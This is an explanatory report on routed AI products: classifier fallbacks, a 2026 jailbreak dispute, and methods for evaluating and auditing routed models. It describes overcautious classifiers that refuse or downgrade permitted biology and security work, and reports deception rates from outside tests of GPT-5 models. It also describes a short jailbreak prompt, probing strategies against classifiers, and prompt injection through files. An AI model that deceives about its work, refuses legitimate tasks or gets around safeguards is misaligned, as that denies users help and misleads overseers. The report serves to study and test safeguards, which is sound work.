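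Anthropic no longer uses a single fallback model. By autumn 2026, flagged biology requests went from Fable 5 to the newer Opus 5, while flagged cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 follows the same pattern, but it refuses attempts to extract its reasoning instead of passing them to another model. A tester therefore needs to test each pair of models on the subject for which the product uses that pair.

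### Does anyone notice repeated attempts?

Notifying users of a model switch helps honest users, but it also lets attackers learn which wordings fail. They can change a few words, try again and see whether the notice appears. How well the safeguards work then depends on how many attempts an attacker gets before Anthropic steps in.

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and attempts are independent. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If Anthropic closes the account after 50 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. An attacker with 20 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts, so monitoring also has to link accounts that belong to the same person.

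Anthropic makes this kind of monitoring possible by requiring that all traffic to models of this class, including traffic from business customers, be kept for 30 days. Staff can then use it to investigate new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic also charges for some refusals that come before any output, including those for biology and frontier AI development, to make large-scale probing more expensive. It says it chose the charged categories because they produce few false positives. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity, presumably because too many of them affect innocent users.

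Listing these measures doesn't show how well they work. To test them, a red team would attack the live product from ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring staff. It would report how many attempts it made before anyone intervened, how long that took, and whether it had already succeeded. A bug bounty can't provide this information because its participants have permission to attack.

### The suspension in June 2026

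On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US export control directive barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models, wherever they were. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

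The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the technique amounted to three words, "Fix this code." Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models.

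Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor, already known, and easy for other public models to find. It also argued that nobody could release a frontier model if regulators recalled models over findings like this.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests that supported the comparison with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

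Much of the dispute came from the two sides judging different claims. Anthropic had claimed that Fable 5 gives attackers nothing they can't get elsewhere, and said at launch that some jailbreaks were likely. A bypass counts against that claim only if it produces something new. But a government that hears a company call its model safe for general use might reasonably expect the classifiers to catch dangerous requests, in which case even one working bypass counts against the claim.

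Anthropic's defence is incomplete because its comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, which were easy to find. An attacker could have pasted in other code and used the same three words to look for flaws that only a model as strong as Mythos 5 can find. To rule this out, someone would need to try the technique on a set of such flaws and see whether the classifiers fired. If they didn't, the bypass was serious despite the easy examples in the report.

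In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. It put fixing simple vulnerabilities on the harmless side and developing exploits among the high-risk uses it means to block. By that list, the classifiers made at least one mistake in allowing the exploit, although it gave the user nothing that Haiku 4.5 wouldn't have provided.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, examined the jailbreak and found it easy, but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, questioned whether security was the real motive, citing the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

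On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also said researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

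The 99% figure applies only to the specific technique in the report. An attacker would reword the request, so a better test would have people invent variations that the classifier's developers hadn't seen. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, as might be expected, since the attack it had to stop was a request to fix code.

### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic proposes a common scale for resolving such disputes. The draft scale scores a cyber jailbreak on how much more it lets attackers do than their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

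If the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers already have, scoring stops and the level is 0. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably be level 0, however easy it was to discover. It would have been useful to agree on this rule before June, and proposing it afterwards looks a little convenient, though Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

A stronger objection to the baseline is that the scale compares a jailbroken model with whatever else is available, including models from other companies. If five developers each release a model that can write the same exploit, each can point to the other four and score its own jailbreak at zero. The comparison is right for deciding whether withdrawing one model would reduce risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable.

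Without an agreed scale, people argue about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### What caution costs harmless users

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose that the rate is exactly 5%, so that 50,000 sessions in a million involve a fallback, and that 100 of the million sessions are malicious. The 100 is an assumption. Even if the classifiers catch all of them, the remaining 49,900 fallbacks hit harmless users:

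harmless share of fallbacks ≥ 1 − malicious sessions / sessions with a fallback = 1 − 100 / 50,000 = 99.8%

The share is higher if the classifiers miss any of the malicious sessions. It is lower if fallbacks are rarer or attackers more common.

| Sessions with a fallback | Harmless share, 100 malicious sessions in a million | Harmless share, 1,000 malicious sessions in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | at least 99.8% | at least 98% |
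| 1% | at least 99% | at least 90% |
| 0.2% | at least 95% | at least 50% |

The classifiers aren't necessarily bad just because 99.8% of the sessions they switch are harmless. Most people who ask about security or biology are harmless, so almost any detector broad enough to catch the rare attacker will mostly catch other people. At a 5% rate, the product switches 499 harmless sessions for each malicious one. That is worthwhile if a malicious session could lead to a serious attack and a harmless user only gets an answer from Opus 4.8.

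Averages can hide how many more harmless sessions a broader classifier switches to another model for each extra attacker it stops. In an invented example with a million sessions and 100 attackers, a narrow classifier triggers in 1% of sessions and catches 95 attackers, while a broad one triggers in 5% and catches all 100. The broad one stops five more attackers but switches 39,995 more harmless sessions, or about 8,000 for each extra attacker. A developer defending a broad classifier should publish this comparison as well as the overall rate.

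Fallbacks also affect some users more than others. At launch, Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist paying for Fable 5 mostly got Opus, while a novelist might never see a fallback. Anthropic later cut the biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, August 2026), but it still didn't recommend the model for professional biology research.

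A harmless user can trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages. A page about malware, for example, could move the conversation to Opus. Checking this material is a sensible defence because attackers can hide instructions in a file, but it also means that anyone who can add text to what the model reads may be able to downgrade another person's conversation.

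### Complaints and Anthropic's defence

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that soon after Fable 5 returned, users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. Amazon, which resells the models, warns customers in AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* that Fable 5.1 has "materially higher" refusal rates than earlier Claude models. It tells them to build software that treats a refusal as a normal result.

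Moussouris objects to "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop cybersecurity defenders, because the bugs remain whether or not a model is allowed to find them. A defender who can't use the best model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds by other means. On this view, a false positive can itself cause harm, so 499 needless switches could do much more harm than making 499 answers slightly worse.

Anthropic accepts that many of the blocks hit harmless requests. It says it deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. A small jailbreak may then unlock only answers within that margin, which are of little use for an attack. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model because it wanted to release the rest of the model's abilities quickly, and it promised to narrow the margin later. It also argues that an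 answer from Opus is far better than a refusal.

The last argument is convincing for the app but weaker for the API, where a block means no answer unless the developer has set up a fallback. The safety margin argument is better, and the Amazon case partly supports it, since the bypass mostly produced work that Anthropic considers routine. But the margin only protects against attackers who get slightly past the classifiers, not against a universal jailbreak, and it burdens users in every session.

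Vetted access can reduce the burden that strict classifiers place on legitimate users. Security professionals who prove who they are can use a less restricted model, while the classifiers stay strict for everyone else. Anthropic has such programmes for cybersecurity and biology. Testers also need to check the vetting process and the security of approved accounts, because an attacker may find it easier to fool the vetting or steal an account than to get past the classifiers.

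### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI has used a similar mechanism for a different risk. In early September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. It argued that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently. These requests would therefore often go to a more capable model, whereas Fable 5 sends flagged requests to a less capable one. Both choices make sense, because the goal is to limit the help available for a cyberattack but to improve the help given to someone in a crisis.

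Later that month, users who had picked GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering their emotional messages. Some inspected the data ChatGPT sent to their browsers and found a model label containing the word "safety". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a router for such messages. He said it switched models message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

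The users' evidence showed that switching happened, but not how often it happened or how often it was right. People who post about a switch have mostly noticed it and disliked it. Someone in real distress who got a better answer would have had little reason to examine their browser traffic.

On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, and began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to it instead. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares this version with the one from August. On prompts with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of answers that broke OpenAI's policies fell from 72.7% to 7.4%. On prompts about unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, it fell from 49.3% to 2.4%. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so these rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

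This is good evidence about the model that receives the conversations, but the addendum doesn't include a test of the router or report how often the system recognises distress or switches someone who is fine. Those figures matter a lot for users who choose an older model. If that model failed as often as the August version of GPT-5 Instant, the overall failure rate would be about 40% with a router that caught half of the relevant messages and about 14% with one that caught 90%. These estimates assume the router is no more likely to miss messages on which the older model fails than other messages.

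A router that switches models when a user is in distress is harder to test than one for cyberattacks, because distress may only become apparent over many messages, none of which is alarming on its own. A fair test would use whole conversations, have clinicians mark where the router should switch models, and measure how many messages late it does so. The test should include novelists writing about suicide and people mentioning a bad day, who are the most likely false positives.

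### Suspected hacking on OpenAI's models

In February 2026, OpenAI reportedly adopted a design closer to Anthropic's. When its systems flagged a request to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as possible hacking, they sent it to the older and less capable GPT-5.2. People doing legitimate security work could apply for verified access.

It isn't clear whether the GPT-6 models do the same. The question matters more for them because of Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI may not need a fallback if a monitor blocks dangerous answers, but outsiders would have to test a block and a switch differently. In both cases they need to know what got through, and after a switch they also need to know how much the second model helped.

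Outsiders can do more of this work on Fable 5, because its API reports which model answered and the category of each block. A group of biologists could send a thousand ordinary questions from their own work and publish the share that triggered a fallback. With ChatGPT's distress routing, testers would have to ask the product after every message which model was active, and asking might affect which model receives the next message.

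## Measuring the product when the answering model varies

Several organisations that tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 received some answers from Claude Opus 4.8. They handled those answers differently, so their scores for "Fable 5" measure different things. Before testing a routed system, evaluators should decide how to handle answers from another model, which version of the product to test, and how to record which model answered.

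### What to hold fixed

A result should name the app, API or coding tool that the requests went through. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, notes that Fable 5's automatic fallback doesn't work through Amazon Bedrock or in batch mode. In those cases, a tester gets refusals where a tester using Anthropic's own API can get answers from Opus.

This is harder to control when testing a model through another company's tool. Endor Labs (2026), a software security company, tested Fable 5 inside the coding assistant Cursor and found that Cursor was serving a mix of "thinking" and "no-thinking" variants. The company saw no fallbacks to Opus 4.8, but it hadn't checked thoroughly enough to rule them out.

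The tester should also record the type of account and its settings. A free account may hit a usage limit that a paid one doesn't, and a vetted security professional may get answers that the classifiers block for everyone else. Because Anthropic lets users turn off automatic switching, two testers with the same subscription can see different behaviour.

The test date matters because a developer can change the safeguards without changing the model's name. Mercor, which tests AI on professional work, compared Fable 5 at its June launch with the version that returned in July. On tasks that involved debugging software from the data it produces while running, the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On another set of software tasks, it fell only from 61.3% to 59.3%. Mercor attributed the decline to the added safeguards.

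The tester should run each conversation several times from a fresh start, because a different reply early on can change what the router or classifier does later.

### Logging every turn

A log that names one model per task is too coarse. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that on most of its benchmarks Fable 5.1 usually began the analysis before a refusal stopped it. The median run of this kind produced about 1,900 tokens and ran four commands before the refusal. If another model then finishes the task, both models have contributed to the result.

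Two models can write parts of the same answer. Anthropic's developer guide *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that if a classifier blocks Fable 5 partway through a reply, the API keeps the text so far and Opus 4.8 continues from there. The tester should grade the whole text, because that is what the user reads, and record where the second model took over.

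Looking for the marker that the API puts in a reply when the model switches will miss some of Opus's turns, because later turns that go straight to Opus have no marker. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record that comes with each reply, which lists every model that worked on it. If several agents share a session, each one switches separately, so the log needs an entry for every turn of every agent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, evaluators had to search separate log events to find out which tasks Opus had answered.

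The Inspect framework records which model wrote each reply and counts the fallbacks in each task. But if a classifier blocks a request and no fallback is available, the task is normally still scored and gets a zero, which UK AISI calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". In a test of dangerous capabilities, that zero would look like evidence that the model couldn't do the task. Testers can set Inspect to report an error instead. They should also record which model grades the answers, because the grader reads the same harmful material and a classifier may block it too.

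### Three ways to score a switched answer

Let *d* be the share of tasks in which another model gave some or all of the answer. Let *u* be the pass rate on the tasks that the named model did alone, and *v* the pass rate on the switched tasks. The tester can then report:

- blended score = (1 − *d*) × *u* + *d* × *v*
- strict score = (1 − *d*) × *u*
- separate scores = *u* and *v*, together with *d*

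The blended score counts a switched answer as the product's own, so a customer who leaves fallback on can use it to see how often the product will do the job. The strict score counts every switch as a failure. It suits a business that has no fallback, or a buyer who wants to know how much work the more expensive model will do. Separate scores give the results for each group of tasks. They are the most useful to publish because a reader can calculate the other two scores from them.

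None of these scores measures the full capability of Fable 5's underlying model, because the classifiers stay on throughout. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI distinguishes capability claims from safeguard claims and model comparisons, and asks evaluators to explain how they checked for refusals that could distort a result. To support a capability claim, a tester needs a version without the classifiers, such as Mythos 5, which outsiders couldn't get in June.

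### The June 2026 tests of Fable 5

Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before launch and published a blended score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. The company recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic reported fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions. The two figures are compatible because tasks and sessions are different units and the index includes more hard science than ordinary use does.

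On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten tests, Fable 5 scored 53%, with 9% of questions falling back to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 alone came second, more than seven points behind. Even if Opus answered every fallback question correctly, Fable 5's strict score, which counts those questions as wrong, would be 44%. If Opus did about as well on them as on the whole test, the strict score would be about 49%, still above Opus's own score.

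The scoring rule mattered far more on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 93.18% with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Vals AI gives a standard error of 1.94 points for the score with the fallback, so chance can't explain the 37.6-point gap.

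That gap is the number of questions Opus answered correctly after a switch, as a share of all questions. About 40% of the product's correct answers (37.6 / 93.18) therefore came from Opus. The two scores aren't enough to calculate Fable 5's exact accuracy on the questions it answered itself, which would also require the number of switched questions. That accuracy was 89% if Opus made none of the product's mistakes, and 100% if Opus made all of them.

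Vals AI's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. That small change is a fair measure for a customer whose work resembles the index as a whole, but it would badly mislead a chemist who relied on it.

The results from Agents' Last Exam are harder to interpret. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, built this benchmark from long professional tasks that experts had completed in their own work. Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, compared with 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its own coding tool and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The Batch's article splits the 22.0% into 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus. Those three rates imply a share of diverted tasks:

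*d* = (22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) ≈ 15%

Rounding could put the estimated fallback rate anywhere between 13% and 17%. But the same article reports refusals on about 35% of tasks, and diverting that many would have given a combined score of 21.0%. Sun and colleagues published only the combined score in their main results, so those results don't resolve the difference. Perhaps the 35% includes every task in which a classifier fired even once, or comes from a different set of runs. Without the counts, neither number is safe to quote as the fallback rate.

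The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% may also be due to chance. The public set has 152 tasks, so 15% is about 23 tasks, and 17.6% of those is about four passes. One more pass would have raised the rate by more than four points.

Some evaluators exclude refused tasks. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on the 917 tasks that both completed, and Fable 5 won by 92.9 to 92.0. Tessl disclosed that it left out 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus finished. Counting those as zeros would have lowered Fable 5's score to about 90.3, below Opus's, assuming Opus did as well on them as on the rest.

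The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some of its reasoning puzzles secret, did not run its verified tests, because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days. When a product's safeguards depend on stored traffic, evaluators with private questions may have to choose between letting the company store them and skipping the tests.

The June scores are now out of date. Snorkel AI, for example, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% on Agents' Last Exam. By September, when Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, it was also publishing the number of switched tasks on the benchmarks where switching mattered most. These counts are enough to calculate the separate scores in the last two columns.

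| Test | Switched tasks | Blended score | Strict score | Fable 5.1 alone | Switched tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% | 16.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% | 69.6% |

On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 scored 41.8% when no classifier interrupted it, far above both published scores. The tasks that trigger a classifier may also be harder, so this result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is two and a half times as good as the Opus models. Vals AI could test this by running the Opus models alone on all 262 tasks and comparing the models' results on the 67 that Fable 5.1 finished by itself.

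### Scoring a safety test

In a test where success means that an attacker got help, strict scoring makes the product look safer because it treats the second model as having given no help. If SRE Bench had tested help with hacking, the strict score would have put the attacker's success rate at 10.7%, compared with the product's actual rate of 22.9%. A safety claim about the product should therefore use the blended failure rate, measured with the fallback settings that users have.

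The blended rate can still hide an unsafe route that few requests take. If one route gets 1% of traffic and gives unsafe answers 5% of the time, it produces an unsafe answer to 0.05% of all requests, or one in 2,000. With a million requests a day, that would be 500 unsafe answers, and a user who could steer requests onto that route would get an unsafe answer 5% of the time.

A test of 1,000 requests would send about ten down this route and have a 61% chance of seeing no failures there. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs

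*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 5,990 requests.

Sending requests directly to the model on the rare route takes about a hundredth as many.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Requests through the router | Requests sent directly to the model |
|---|---|---|
| See the route used at least once | 299 | Not applicable |
| See at least one unsafe answer from it | about 5,990 | 59 |
| Estimate its failure rate to within two percentage points | about 46,000 | about 460 |

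A tester can see failures from a rare route without noticing that they came from that route. If the main route fails 0.1% of the time, 6,000 requests should produce about six failures there and three on the rare route. Without a log of which route handled each request, the tester sees nine failures in 6,000 and has no reason to suspect anything. The log would show that three of those failures came from only 60 requests, which stands out immediately. To detect the problem from blended scores alone, by comparing this product with one whose failure rate is 0.1% on every route, the tester would need about 81,000 requests for each product, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

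The direct test takes few resources, but it has to use the kind of requests that the router would send to that model. A developer can run a large set of requests through the router alone, keep those that take the rare route, and test the model on them. For a cascade, or a classifier that can interrupt an answer, the tester also has to generate the answers.

Repeating the same requests adds less information than the number of answers suggests, because a model that fails on a request once is likely to fail on it again. A standard correction is

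effective sample size = number of answers / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *k* is the number of repeats and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same request. Five repeats of 60 requests make 300 answers, but if *ρ* is 0.5 they are worth only 100 independent ones.

The longer a conversation runs, the more likely it is to use a rare route at least once. If each turn has an independent 1% chance of taking that route, about 18% of 20-turn conversations will use it. The tester should report the rate per conversation as well as per turn.

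### Identifying the model without a label

Measuring the product is much harder if it doesn't report which model answered, and developers sometimes hide more than that. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with some safeguards that users couldn't see. It later apologised and called them "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic also revised its system card to describe a safeguard on frontier AI development that triggers a fallback to an Opus model.

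Most research on identifying an unlabelled model addresses a different concern, that a company reselling access to an expensive model may secretly be serving a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined the main methods. The hardest case to detect was a quantised copy, which stores the original model's numbers less precisely to save money.

| Method | How it works | Results and limits |
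|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | The tester asks who made it | Gives the model family at best, and a hidden instruction can change the answer |
| Text classifier | A program learns each model's style from samples | About 98% accurate between different models and 80% between sizes of one model in earlier work, but no better than chance on quantised copies |
| Model equality testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) | The tester compares many replies with replies from a trusted copy | Detection falls to about 5%, the false alarm rate, when a quantised copy gives 20% of the replies |
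| Log probabilities | The tester compares the probability assigned to each word with a trusted copy's | The most sensitive software method, but needs a copy of the model and data that many companies withhold |

Routed products often combine a large and a small model from one family, so the 80% figure is the most relevant. That accuracy is too low for labeling individual replies. If a small model writes 1% of the replies and the classifier is right 80% of the time about each model, only about 4% of the replies it attributes to the small model will come from that model.

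The newest method in this line is cheap and, in the right conditions, very accurate. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that asks a model to choose from a short list of options such as numbers, letters or colours. Models have different favourites, so the pattern of choices is a fingerprint. The audit asks five such questions 50 times each, compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source, and combines the evidence from all five in a statistical test. For the four models studied in most detail, it gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents per audit.

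They also estimated the share of requests that a substitute model was answering. In simulations with an even split between two models, the typical error was about six percentage points with 50 answers per question. With 500 per question, it was below two points for every split they show. An error of that size may still be too large to confirm a route that takes 1% of traffic.

A bigger problem for a product like GPT-5 is that the estimate assumes every request has the same chance of going to the substitute. Choosing a colour is easy, so a router that sorts by difficulty would probably send all 250 questions to the fast model, and the audit would miss the reasoning model. A tester could ask the questions just after a suspected switch, which might work if the product stays on the new model for the rest of the conversation. It wouldn't work with ChatGPT's distress router, which chose a model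 for each message.

False alarms are also likely. By design, the test wrongly flags about 5% of honest services when their settings match the trusted source's. When Miao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol a persona, a long context or a preference for certain options, every audit flagged it, although the model was the same. Even small changes, such as adding a neutral instruction, often set off the test on some models. Chat apps usually add hidden instructions, so comparing one with the plain API could flag an app that is serving the model it names.

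A company that wants to cheat can also recognise known test questions and send them to the advertised model. Cai and colleagues think the strongest protection is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that can prove which model is running. In their test, it reduced the amount of text the system could produce by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one. An outsider can't install it, so the company running the product has to agree to use it.

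## Judging a developer's safety report

Outsiders often can't tell which model answered them, so for most routed systems they have to rely on the developer's own report. A report can contain hundreds of accurate results and still leave out the one a particular reader needs. These questions help readers find such gaps.

1. Which models did the developer test? The list should include every model that can answer a user.
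2. Which tests did each model take? A small model may appear in the report but have skipped most of the tests.
3. Which safeguards were on? Testing the bare model shows what people could get if the safeguards failed. Testing with everything switched on shows what they can get now.
4. Did the developer measure the router, or only describe it?
5. Which claim do the results support? It might be a traffic average, a worst-model rate, an attack success rate, or a claim about what the strongest model can do.

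The table gives short answers for the system cards that OpenAI published with GPT-5 and Anthropic published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Question | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two in detail, three smaller ones mainly in an appendix | One underlying model with and without its safeguards, and Opus 4.8 for comparison |
| Tests for each | Most for gpt-5-thinking, few for gpt-5-main-mini | Many on only one of the two configurations |
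| Safeguards | Biology monitor mostly tested apart from the models | On for some tests, off for others |
| Router | Described but not measured | Classifiers attacked by red teams, with block rates from one audit |
| Claims supported | Failure rates of single models, and what the strongest can do | What the underlying model can do, and roughly how the public product handles misuse |

### The GPT-5 card

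OpenAI compared each main model with the one it replaced, which helps a customer decide whether to upgrade. But the results describe separate models, and OpenAI ran far fewer tests on some than on others.

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking-mini | gpt-5-main-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content, jailbreaks and harmful images | Yes | Yes | In the appendix | In the appendix |
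| Flattering the user | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Short factual questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simulated network attacks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deception | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside tests by METR and Apollo Research | Yes | No | No | No |

The most important gap is in the deception row, which has no score for gpt-5-main, the model that answered most questions in ChatGPT. OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or what the model did. In one test, researchers removed the images from a set of questions about charts, and gpt-5-thinking replied deceptively 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. OpenAI explains that deception is harder to study in a model that doesn't write out its reasoning. However, a grader can spot a confident description of a missing chart from the answer alone, so OpenAI could have run at least this test on gpt-5-main.

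### What outside tests of one model can show

METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, spent three weeks evaluating gpt-5-thinking. It tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead researchers strategically about its abilities, or to copy itself and operate beyond human control. METR was right to focus on gpt-5-thinking, because these conclusions are mostly about capability, and if the strongest model can't do something, the weaker ones probably can't either. There are exceptions, such as the mini model's better results on network attacks, but METR thought its conclusions held with some margin.

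Apollo Research put gpt-5-thinking in more than 180 simulated environments designed to elicit deception. The model acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, half the rate for o3. A version of the same model that OpenAI had trained to comply with nearly everything acted deceptively in 28%. The two versions have similar abilities, so most of the difference must come from training. A tendency like this doesn't carry over from a strong model to a weaker one with different training, so gpt-5-main's rate could be well above or below 4%.

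A reader can therefore apply METR's result to the whole product, with some caution, but should apply Apollo's only to gpt-5-thinking.

### Where OpenAI applied its biology safeguards

The biology monitor and the system for finding and banning dangerous users both cover gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI rates "High" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI doesn't explain why neither covers gpt-5-main.

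The GPT-5 system card also doesn't specify whether there is a monitor for gpt-5-thinking-nano, a still smaller reasoning model that OpenAI offers to software developers. Suppose a business builds its own router that sends hard questions to gpt-5-thinking and easy ones to nano. OpenAI has said that gpt-5-thinking has a monitor, but the business can't tell from the card whether the easy questions are monitored too.

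OpenAI also ran its tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest verbosity it had trained into the models, which is above the highest setting customers can choose through its API. This is sensible for finding out the most a model can do, but the scores don't reflect the typical user's experience. OpenAI warns that changing the verbosity can change the results.

### What the GPT-5 card reports about the router

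OpenAI describes the router in the card's introduction but reports no measurements of it. Readers can't tell what share of requests each model answered, how often the router chose well, where it sent harmful requests, or whether users could steer it. OpenAI presumably had some of this information, because it was training the router on measured correctness and users' choices.

Which model answers a request matters for ordinary users as well as attackers. OpenAI lists health among ChatGPT's most common uses. On a set of hard health questions, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2% and gpt-5-main scored 25.5%. Someone who describes chest pain in simple words might get either model, and the system card does not give the probability of each.

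OpenAI says that it tested the system "end-to-end directly in the final product", but it doesn't make clear whether this included testing the router. The red-teaming took place on an internal platform, through the API, and inside ChatGPT. The ChatGPT exercise that OpenAI describes was a two-week attack on the product's connections to other services. Two outside groups looked for ways to smuggle instructions to the model through material such as emails. They reported 47 findings, of which 10 were notable, and OpenAI changed some safeguards before release. This tested the product, since such an attack depends on more than the model, but OpenAI doesn't report which models were answering or whether anyone tried to change that.

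Other exercises deliberately bypassed the router. For example, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to plan violent attacks with gpt-5-thinking and o3 side by side, in an interface that hid the models' names. They judged gpt-5-thinking safer 65% of the time. This helps compare the two reasoning models, but it doesn't show what would happen if the same people typed the same requests into ChatGPT.

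Microsoft's red team found that gpt-5-thinking could do better at recognising and responding to some people in mental or emotional distress. This result looks more important in hindsight, because a month later OpenAI announced that it would route such conversations to a reasoning model. The finding and the decision could both be right if gpt-5-main handled distress even worse, but the August card has no comparison of the two models on this.

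The card's closest thing to a product-level result is on sycophancy, or excessive flattery. OpenAI took a random sample of replies from early live trials and found that sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. If OpenAI had sampled all of ChatGPT's replies in the same way after launch, whichever model wrote them, it would have measured the traffic average for this harm.

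### The configuration rule in the Fable 5 card

Anthropic chose a configuration for each test. It used Mythos 5, without safeguards, to show the underlying model's capabilities, and Fable 5, with safeguards, to match what the public gets. It promised to label each result clearly.

The rule is reasonable, and Anthropic can apply it more neatly than most developers could because the two configurations have the same weights. But it leaves a lot to Anthropic's judgement, so a reader has to check the label on every result. The labels can also be wrong; two days after publication, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on charts in three sections.

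| Area | What Anthropic tested | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | The underlying model, often a version that rarely refuses | To find the most it can do |
| Cyber skills | Mythos 5 | Fable 5's classifiers fired on all the tests |
| Harmful requests, child safety and mental health | Both | To reflect the different ways people use Claude |
| Social stereotypes | Mythos 5 | The extra safeguards are irrelevant |
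| Political even-handedness | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 isn't in the Claude app |
| Malicious use of agents | Mythos 5, with a version that rarely refuses for influence campaigns | To separate the model from its safeguards |
| General behaviour | Mythos 5, plus a smaller audit of Fable 5 | To focus on the model, with a partial check of the product |

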